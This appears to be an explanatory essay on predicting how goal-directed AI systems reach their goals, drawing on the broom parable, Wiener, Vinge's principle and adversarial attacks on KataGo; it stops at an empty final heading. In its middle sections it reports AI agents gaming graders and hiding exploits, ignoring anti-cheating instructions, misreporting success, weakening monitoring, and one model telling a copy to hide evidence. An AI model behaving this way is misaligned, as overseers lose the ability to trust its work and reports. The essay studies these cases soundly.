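# Can we predict how a goal-directed system will reach its goal?

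## What it means to predict how a system will reach its goal

A goal-directed system selects actions by their expected success in bringing about some outcome. Examples include a chess program that searches for moves leading to checkmate and software that looks for the cheapest way to deliver a thousand parcels. People who use such a system usually know what result they want and have some idea, often a vague one, of what the system will do to reach it. Researchers who study automation have long asked how far people can trust that idea, and the question has become a practical one now that companies give long tasks to AI programs that act with little supervision.

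### The broom and the cauldron

In the 1940 Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse plays a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to direct advanced AI, recast the story as a computer program in a talk at Google. MIRI published the talk in 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

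The program has a scoring rule, which gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It also has a search, which goes through actions the broom could take, predicts the score after each, and outputs one that does relatively well. In mathematics, "argmax" means the option that makes a quantity largest. Soares calls the search "sorta-argmax" because a real program has no time to examine every option.

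Since the broom cannot be certain what an action will lead to, the program compares actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an action leaves the cauldron full with probability p, its expected utility is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which equals p. A program that maximizes expected utility therefore maximizes the probability of a full cauldron, which is a much bigger task than filling one. Suppose the broom has already brought p to 99.9%. Another pail might still help, because the cauldron could have a leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. If the pail raises p to 99.95%, expected utility rises by 0.0005, whereas stopping adds nothing. The scoring rule subtracts nothing for effort or water, so the program chooses the pail and then makes the same comparison again.

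The example is instructive because the goal looked so modest. The broom does not earn a point for every bucket, and its score can never exceed 1. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had also observed, in an earlier talk at Stanford, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, that a probability can always get a little closer to 1, so a rule of this kind never implies that the system will stop after a finite amount of effort.

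Mickey would have stopped much sooner, because he cares about more than the cauldron. Soares writes out a few terms the broom's rule omits: minus 10 if the workshop floods, minus 1,000,000 if someone dies, plus 0.2 if it's funny. Suppose the extra pail also raises the chance of a flood by one percentage point. Under Mickey's fuller rule, the pail still gains 0.0005 for the cauldron but loses 0.1 for the added flood risk, so a broom using that rule would put the pail down.

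The argument holds only if the program keeps looking for higher scores, has time and materials to spare, and can still take some action that raises the probability. A broom whose program ended once its estimate reached 99% would stop there. Even if these conditions hold, the argument shows only that the broom will keep doing something about the cauldron. It might inspect the metal for cracks or stand guard. The flood comes from the cartoon, and Yudkowsky concedes that reasoning from the cartoon is arguing from fictional evidence, though he finds the outcome plausible for a system with this rule.

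### The terms

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. The broom's final goal is a full cauldron, and getting hold of a pail is an instrumental goal. In Yudkowsky's telling, the broom also makes more brooms so that the cauldron will still fill if something happens to the original. Nobody programmed an urge to reproduce into the broom. The search selects the extra brooms because they raise the probability of a full cauldron, and even a small increase is enough.

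The route is the sequence of actions and intermediate states by which a system reaches its goal. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, including situations that never come up. "Fetch a pail whenever the water stands below the brim" is a policy, and the route it produces depends on the cauldron. The system makes one trip if the cauldron is nearly full already, and endless trips if it has a hole in the bottom. Someone can therefore know a system's policy exactly and still mispredict its route because they don't know enough about the world in which it acts.

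The broom's scoring rule is a simple reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. Engineers can build or train a system to make that number large. The broom is built to apply its rule every time it chooses an action. When engineers train a system instead, they use the reward function to adjust its behaviour, and any goal the system ends up with may match the reward function during training but differ from it elsewhere.

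A side effect is a change to the world that the stated goal neither requires nor forbids. The flood is a side effect because the scoring rule gives a full cauldron a score of 1 whether the room is dry or under water.

This vocabulary doesn't imply that a system has feelings or a will. Soares told Nautilus, a science magazine, that the broom goes wrong by doing its task too well, not by rebelling. The argument for describing advanced systems by utilities is that inconsistent preferences waste resources. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will spend a great deal of money on car rides in a circle. He argues that a system without such self-defeating habits will behave as if it had consistent utilities, whatever goes on inside it. How close today's AI systems come to that ideal is a contested empirical question.

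### The straight-line assumption

Mickey pictured a pail, some trips to the water and a full cauldron. His picture contained three claims:

- The system will reach its stated goal.
- It will do so by the route its designers expect.
- Nothing else of importance will change.

We can call these three claims together "the straight-line assumption", though this is not an established term. Few people would defend all three if asked outright, but designers tend to make the assumption without noticing, through what they leave out of their instructions.

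The claims can fail separately. In the film, the cauldron does fill, and the broom starts on the expected route but continues past the point where Mickey thought it would end. The resulting flood breaks the third claim. If the broom instead pushed the cauldron under a leaking gutter, only the second claim would fail, and Mickey might be delighted. Users often want a system to find a route they didn't expect. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an essay on how AI systems might come to have dangerous aims, gives the example of a request for a great television at a great price, where people might want an assistant to find ways they had not thought of, including negotiating with other people. A broom that carried every pail just as Mickey imagined could still do harm if it emptied the well that the neighbours drink from. The third claim also requires somebody to judge which changes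 are "of importance", since carrying water always wets the floor a little.

The word "straight" can mislead, since the shortest route may be one nobody expected. Soares cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that varies designs at random and keeps those that score best) to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular, repeating signal. The evolved circuit used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from the test device and played it back to that device. It did not use the chip's capacitor. The algorithm found this design through a very simple search of a small set of designs, without anything like cunning. Soares adds that in a computer simulation, the algorithm might have behaved as its designers intended. The physical circuit board offered possibilities that a simulation would have left out.

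The number of available options matters in the cauldron case too. Yudkowsky points out that if the broom could only leave the cauldron full or leave it empty, its crude rule would cause little trouble, because the broom's best option would also be Mickey's. Trouble starts when the system has options the rule's author never considered. On this reasoning, the straight-line assumption is a good guess for a dishwasher, which can do only a few things, and a worse one for a system that can do many.

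### Four things one may try to predict

"Predicting what the system will do" can mean several different things. Suppose a broom is enchanted to fill a cauldron with water. We might predict only the result, such as that the cauldron will be full by evening. We might also predict the kinds of intermediate steps, such as that the broom will find some source of water and some way to carry it. More ambitiously, we could predict the exact steps, including which pail the broom will use and how many trips it will make. We could also predict the side effects, such as a damp floor or a flood.

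A person can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. Soares borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot goes to the supermarket for milk and one path is much safer than another according to its model of the world. Anyone who knows this can predict that the robot will take the safer path, because it can't bring back milk if it is wrecked, but they may not know where it will cross the road or which carton it will pick up.

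A forecaster can reason backwards from a goal to predict something about the result and the steps that lead to it, but not about side effects, which the goal by definition does not mention. To foresee the flood, Mickey would have had to think about the drain and the slope of the floor as well as the broom. Sometimes the only way to foresee a side effect is to foresee the exact steps that cause it. Someone responsible for the building therefore needs more than the forecast of the result that would satisfy someone who only wants the water. Soares similarly says that writing code that works on the path an engineer has in mind is much easier than writing code that works on "all the paths you weren't visualizing".

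### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this concern in 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, citing programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could play markedly better than the person who wrote it, using tactics that person might not have foreseen. By then, the programmer could predict the winner of the next game fairly well, but the moves much less well.

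Wiener argued that when a machine learns in this way, its designer no longer effectively understands many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions. He thought people might in principle be able to understand any machine they make eventually, but the machine might finish its task long before they do. A prediction of any of the four kinds is therefore useful only if it comes while someone can still intervene. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

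Wiener also used the sorcerer's apprentice, along with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. The money arrives as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. The man gets the exact sum he wished for, but in a way he would never have accepted. Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for people to interfere efficiently once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning leaves open two remedies, stating the purpose correctly or keeping the ability to interfere.

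His cases vary in strength as evidence. The checkers programs were real and support the claim that a machine's steps can surprise its maker, but they harmed nobody. The harmful cases were hypothetical. In the most serious one, a machine learns to fight from a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and it adopts a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival. The bottle factory follows the expected route, and the owner's mistake is setting no limit on the result.

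### Where opinions divide

Writers since Wiener have disagreed about which of the four things anyone can foresee. Some expect a sufficiently capable system to understand what its users meant, and so take the route they had in mind. Others hold that as a system becomes more capable, its results become easier to predict and its steps harder, just as a weak chess player can expect a master to win without being able to predict the moves. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that we can also predict the kinds of intermediate step, because survival, resources and a few other aims help with almost any final goal. Their critics reply that they assume more about a system's goals and circumstances than anyone knows, so we can predict less from their argument than it appears. The most sceptical view, which has roots in the work of the sociologist Robert Merton, is that nobody can trace the consequences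 of pursuing a complex goal through a long chain of events.

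## The case that a capable system will take the route its users meant

The enchanted broom can plan well enough to build more brooms, yet it never takes into account that Mickey doesn't want a flooded workshop. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore think this combination is implausible in an advanced machine. They argue that a system clever enough to carry out a complicated plan is clever enough to see when the plan is not what its users asked for. If they are right, the straight-line assumption becomes safer as systems become more capable.

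### The gardener and the flamethrower

Loosemore imagines a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick some strawberries. Its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. But the gardener also knows enough about strawberries to predict that only smears of charcoal will reach the kitchen, and it can hear the people there protesting. Everything it knows, apart from its planner's output, counts against the plan.

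A machine that went ahead anyway would have to treat its planner as infallible while understanding that the planner had just failed. Loosemore calls this the "doctrine of logical infallibility" and thinks it ludicrous to expect it of a superintelligent machine. The gardener could instead switch to a safe mode, for example.

His alternative is a system that checks each plan against a very large number of "weak constraints", pieces of background knowledge that each push a judgement one way without settling it. People recognise a scene in much the same way. They combine a thousand small clues into one interpretation and quickly notice any clue that clashes badly with the rest. A great many facts count against burning the strawberries, so the system could approve that plan only if it missed most of them at once.

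Loosemore's argument is a good answer to stories in which a machine misreads a sentence and never checks its reading. It works less well where people disagree about the right answer. Engineers can train a network to recognise chairs because they can label pictures of chairs. But people often disagree about what is good for them, and somebody has to decide which answers the system should learn. The argument also applies only to machines built roughly as Loosemore recommends.

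### Requests in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini pointed to language-model agents, an existing kind of program that seems much closer to Loosemore's gardener than to the broom. A language-model agent is a language model that receives a task and tools and acts over many steps. In the designs they discuss, text files hold sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The agent records what it observes, and the language model reads the relevant sentences and writes the next plan.

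People can give a language-model agent its goal in ordinary words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with an experiment in which researchers tried to teach a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over, which raised the underside without stacking anything. A user would tell a language-model agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones. GPT-4, the OpenAI model Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind, could already identify turning a brick over as a bad way to do that.

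They make a similar point about a system that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it collected keys as though they mattered in themselves. A language-model agent could work out that spare keys don't open anything. Its users could also read its plan, or add a limit in plain words, such as "Do not harm humans".

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that the underlying language model might develop goals of its own and covertly include them in its plans. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it would have no reason to mislead and would not know which answers might influence the agent. That reply is less convincing now that METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, has observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about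 the environment in which METR was testing it.

### The cancer cure

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes in full Stuart Russell's well-known example of a system that does as it is told with terrible results. People ask a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. The hurry seems reasonable, since by Russell's figure someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds.

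Within hours, the system has read the entire biomedical literature and proposed millions of promising but untested compounds. It now needs people to test them on. More patients would allow more trials at once, and the request gave no weight to how the patients got their tumours, so within weeks the system has induced several kinds of tumour in every living person.

This plan is harder to rule out than the flamethrower. Burning the strawberries defeats the gardener's own goal, so the gardener could reject that plan just by checking whether any strawberries would be left. Inducing tumours, in Russell's telling, is the fastest way to a cure, so the system would reject that plan only if it gave weight to something the request left out.

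Thorstad, in a wider critique of the claim that AI systems will seek power, replies that we shouldn't assume an advanced system would have such a primitive understanding of instructions. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and answered that its goal would be to "eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently".

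GPT-4o is an older model, which Thorstad himself calls far from the best. He presented the plan to it and invited it to object, so the exchange doesn't show how the model would act if it had to search for the fastest cure, with laboratories to use and a score that depended on speed. Still, the answer shows that a language model can supply the considerations missing from Russell's request. For Russell's story to come true with such a model, the system would have to know what people meant and do something else.

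### Understanding an intention and being moved by it

Many of Loosemore's critics think this could easily happen. Suppose the broom understood Mickey perfectly and, for every action it considered, correctly predicted how wet the floor would get and how upset he would be. The score would still depend only on whether the cauldron was full, so Mickey's distress would affect the choice only if it affected the cauldron, for instance by making him come downstairs and take the pail away. A broom that foresaw this could lock the door, so understanding him better might even make matters worse.

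People can also understand a purpose without adopting it. Someone may know that natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, and still use contraception without feeling that they have made a mistake. On this view, Pinker and Loosemore are right that a very capable system would know what its users wanted, but they still need to show that this knowledge would determine what the system did.

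Whether a capable system takes the route its users meant depends on how it is built. If the same process works out what people meant and chooses the plan, better understanding should lead to plans closer to what they meant. If one part of the system models people and another ranks plans by a fixed score, the system can understand people better without ranking its plans any differently. Language-model agents appear to be the first kind, because the same model reads the request and writes the plan. However, companies also train these models with reward functions, which can reward behaviour that differs from what a user asks for.

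*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), written for MIRI, summarises a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model with assumptions about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, to see what it would do when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as training progressed. Knowing that a model understands what its users want would not lead anyone to expect that trend.

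### Cheating on tests

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, or reward hacking if the system was trained. METR's June 2025 report on reward hacking in the most advanced models of the time included a comparison of five prompts, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| What the prompt added | Rate of reward hacking |
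|---|---|
| Nothing (the original prompt) | 80% |
| A request to keep to the kinds of solution that the task's author probably had in mind | 95% |
| A polite request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero does not give the number of attempts behind each rate, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance, but none of the additions brought the rate below 70%. Misunderstanding might explain the result with the original prompt, because a model asked to get a good score could take the score to be the whole task. That explanation is much less convincing when the prompt explicitly forbids cheating.

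The models' written reasoning also suggests that some cheating may come from a mistaken idea of what the user would accept. Kunvar Thaman, who built a benchmark for reward hacking, found an explicit written rationale in 72% of the episodes he studied. He takes this to suggest that models often regard their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. This explanation does not fit every case, since Rogero reports that models sometimes ignore instructions against cheating while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

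METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an estimate of a model's ability can depend on the route the model takes. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

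METR does not consider either figure robust. The lower one has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and the higher one is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts did not help, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Judging by other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR did not believe the model was far ahead of its rivals.

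GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Someone who looked only at the final scores would have counted both attempts as successes.

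METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide the evidence. This is hard to explain as ignorance of what the overseers wanted, since the model would have had little reason to hide behaviour it thought they wanted. METR cautions that prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

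Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat less, as one would expect if understanding what users meant were enough. In tests by Cursor, a code editor company, more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, a set of tests designed to expose cheating, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, which covers longer coding jobs, more capable models cheated less. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares five models and also finds differences between model families. In that comparison, o3 cheated by far the most, often even after instructions not to, and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The way a company trains its models may matter as much as how capable they are.

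### What the defence keeps

The straight-line assumption is hard to reconcile with agents' behaviour on difficult tests with automatic graders, and with the 2026 incidents in which agents attacked outside companies' systems during evaluations. Evidence from everyday work is more favourable to it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between software developers and AI agents, looking for breakdowns that showed up when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

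One study of coding agents found about 13 breakdowns per 100 user messages when the agent worked inside a code editor, and about 5 per 100 when developers used it from the command line, so most messages led to no visible complaint. When something went wrong, the developer usually lost only effort and trust. Of 16,118 breakdowns, 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. The overall breakdown rate also fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

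An AI judge attributed 36% of the breakdowns to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and 15% to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. The figures are rough, since the judge matched human experts on the cause only 72% of the time and could not determine it for 27% of the breakdowns. But they suggest that unclear requests are no longer the main difficulty. These cases do not show that the agent was pursuing some other goal, because an agent may disregard a clear instruction for many reasons, including unreliability.

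Other figures are less reassuring. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study of command-line sessions, which found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. Their own count was stricter. It excluded nearly half of the possible breakdowns for lack of evidence and missed those that developers quietly fixed themselves. Even by this count, small risks added up, and the chance of at least one breakdown in a session was 34% if the previous session on the same project had gone smoothly and 52% if it had not.

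Serious dishonesty was much rarer. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the AI research group Transluce used an AI judge to look for flagrant or highly consequential cases. In SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, Transluce found that agents severely misreported success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%.

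A developer who asks for an ordinary piece of code can therefore expect the agent to understand the request and, most of the time, do roughly what they had in mind. This is much of what Pinker and Loosemore predicted, but the result depends partly on developers checking the work. Among the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues could see someone resolve, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% and after the developer objected in 91%.

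## The case that the result can be predicted but the steps cannot

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a system much better at a task than its users will often take a route they would not have thought of. He argues that they can still predict where the system will end up, and that this prediction becomes more reliable as the system improves. Pinker and Loosemore instead expect a very capable system to take the route its users had in mind.

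### Vinge's principle

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could have played as well as it did by making those moves. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, generalizes this in its entry *Vinge's Principle*, which says that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. People who write a superhuman chess program therefore can't predict exactly what it will play without a computer's help.

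According to Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the principle after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who had stressed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than humans. When Vinge tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell answered, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

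The argument rules out only predicting every move correctly, since even a beginner can often predict that Deep Blue will retake a captured queen. A reader of the Arbital entry also objected that someone could work out every move by doing Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle, though the reader conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. Running a second copy of the program would be quicker. The argument therefore limits what people can foresee by their own reasoning in time to use it.

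### Vingean uncertainty

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for becoming less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome when the program is sufficiently intelligent. Yudkowsky presents this as an alternative to the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

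We can also predict where a person will end up without predicting the steps they will take. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to make completely different turns.

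People usually predict the future by starting from the present and working forward, as astronomers do with the planets. A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict that they will arrive without working out the steps in between, or even knowing where the journey starts. But he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey and knows the city well enough to get there.

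Yudkowsky also asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster, if one plays too badly to tell their moves apart. For either player, he would guess the move that looks best to him. The belief is still testable, because it implies that their game will probably end in a winning position for Kasparov.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, so moves given a probability of 5% happen 5% of the time. The forecast is therefore well calibrated, but it is almost useless for predicting the move.

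A second player, RandomBlue, could pick each move by drawing at random from the observer's own forecast of Deep Blue's move. The observer must then give each of RandomBlue's possible moves a 5% probability as well, so the two forecasts for the next move are identical. But the observer should expect to lose badly to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue's moves are random.

A simplified position shows how this is possible. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 moves wins and the other 19 lose, and that Deep Blue can find the winning move but the observer can't. A player's chance of winning is the sum, over all 20 moves, of the chance that it makes the move times the chance that the move wins given that this player chose it. For the observer, the chance of each move is 5% for both players. The chance that a chosen move wins is 100% for Deep Blue, because it would not have chosen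 a losing move, and 5% for RandomBlue, whose choice is no evidence that the move wins. Deep Blue's chance of winning is therefore 20 × 0.05 × 1, or 100%, and RandomBlue's is 20 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 5%.

If the observer could calculate which move wins, they would assign 100% probability to Deep Blue making that move. RandomBlue, drawing from that forecast, would make the same move and win as surely as Deep Blue.

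The difference therefore depends on the observer's lack of logical omniscience, the ability to know everything that follows from one's beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein explain the idea with a box that contains an elaborate contraption. A ball goes in at the top and comes out through one of two chutes. Under standard probability theory, anyone who knows exactly which contraption is in the box also knows where the ball will come out, but a real person could study the complete plans and still not know. Likewise, the rules of chess determine whether a move wins, but reading them doesn't make the answer obvious.

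### Why a surprising move is a bad sign for the opponent

Suppose the observer gives a 60% chance to a promising capture and a 1% chance to a move that seems to throw away a knight. If RandomBlue makes the knight move, the observer has probably just won a knight, but if Deep Blue makes it, the observer should suspect a trap and expect to lose sooner.

EU[x] is Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move x. Deep Blue plays a move only if that move has the highest estimate, so if it plays the knight move z instead of the capture x, EU[z] must be greater than EU[x]. This may be partly because the capture was worse than the observer thought. But the knight move also had to beat 18 other moves that the observer considered more sensible, so it was probably much better than it looked. The observer therefore learns something about the moves Deep Blue rejected as well as the one it made.

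All this assumes that Deep Blue's estimates are better than the observer's. If they are not, a move that looks like a blunder to the observer may be a blunder.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made both good and bad moves that surprised experts in March 2016, when it played five games of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a spot so unusual that some professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and many players came to admire the move. In the fourth game, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo made several more moves that baffled the commentators. These moves were bad, and AlphaGo lost.

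### When the view applies

Yudkowsky's forecast requires a rich domain, an agent stronger than the observer, and a goal the observer knows. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if more computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because people can learn to play it perfectly and a superhuman program can do no better than draw with them. Guessing a long random password is not rich either, because a wrong guess gives no hint of how to improve, so a cleverer guesser has no advantage.

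An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't predict which outcome the agent will bring about, however capable it is. Yudkowsky allows one exception, called instrumental convergence, in which some intermediate aims may be recognisable even when the machine's final goal is unknown.

An agent may also have options that an observer can't imagine. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable when an observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but containable in the room, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. In the stronger form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know, so the observer wouldn't recognise a good plan even if they saw it. For example, someone in the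 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to bring in cold river water, but couldn't tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would work.

A system doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them in this way. Yudkowsky notes that it may be less competent than people overall but search among options they find hard to think about, and he believes most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be seen as cases of this. Bird and Layzell's evolved radio (2002) is a good example. Soares used it to show how physical hardware can offer unforeseen options.

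Soares's version, in which the radio did the oscillator's job, simplifies the original report. *The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve a circuit from ten transistors that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without a capacitor. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

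Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds when the test took samples. Even some of the real oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

The genetic algorithm was not a better engineer than Layzell, so Vinge's principle does not explain his surprise. The case also shows that Yudkowsky's forecast works only if "knowing the goal" means knowing what the system actually optimizes. A forecaster who expected evolution to find high scores would have been right, since the radios scored well, but one who expected oscillators would have been wrong, because the algorithm selected for the score rather than for the oscillator Layzell wanted.

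### A superhuman player that loses to bad ones

Go is a good test of whether results are as predictable as Yudkowsky suggests, because the game is complex, its goal is clear, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

Researchers trained a program, the adversary, to play against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, which makes them better at Go in general. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and it chose each move by using KataGo's neural network to estimate how KataGo would reply. It could therefore anticipate many of KataGo's moves, but only with a machine's help, the kind of help that Vinge's principle excludes.

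The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo without search, which chose moves directly from its neural network without examining possible continuations. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a very different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

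This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

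The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

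From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and its win rate at 4,096 visits recovered to 47%.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three broader defences. The first was more of the same special training, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The researchers then trained new attackers against all three.

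| Program under attack | Visits per move | Best attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

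The table can't be used to rank the defences, because each attacker had a different amount of training and the programs differ in strength. All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any particular attack took little computing power, and the defences did make new attacks take more of it than before. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that went into the nine-round program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, but a version of that attack won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might also protect a program against new ones.

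### How much of the forecast survives

We should still expect KataGo to beat ordinary opponents, including the world champion. The attackers searched for its weaknesses over millions of moves, and most tasks involve no such opponent. But the studies show that a very confident forecast of the result, based on an excellent record, can still be wrong in circumstances the record doesn't cover.

The adversarial results against KataGo also make it harder to say what "stronger than the observer" means. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. An amateur who had read about the ring attack could predict one of KataGo's mistakes, despite being unable to match its normal play.

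Yudkowsky could reply that his forecast was meant for more advanced systems, so the Go studies don't count against it. Arbital describes an "efficient" agent as one that "never makes a mistake you can predict", and KataGo plainly falls short of that standard. But it is hard to tell when a system has met it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Anyone judging by its games would have confidently expected KataGo to beat a player who loses to amateurs.

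### What a forecast of the result leaves out

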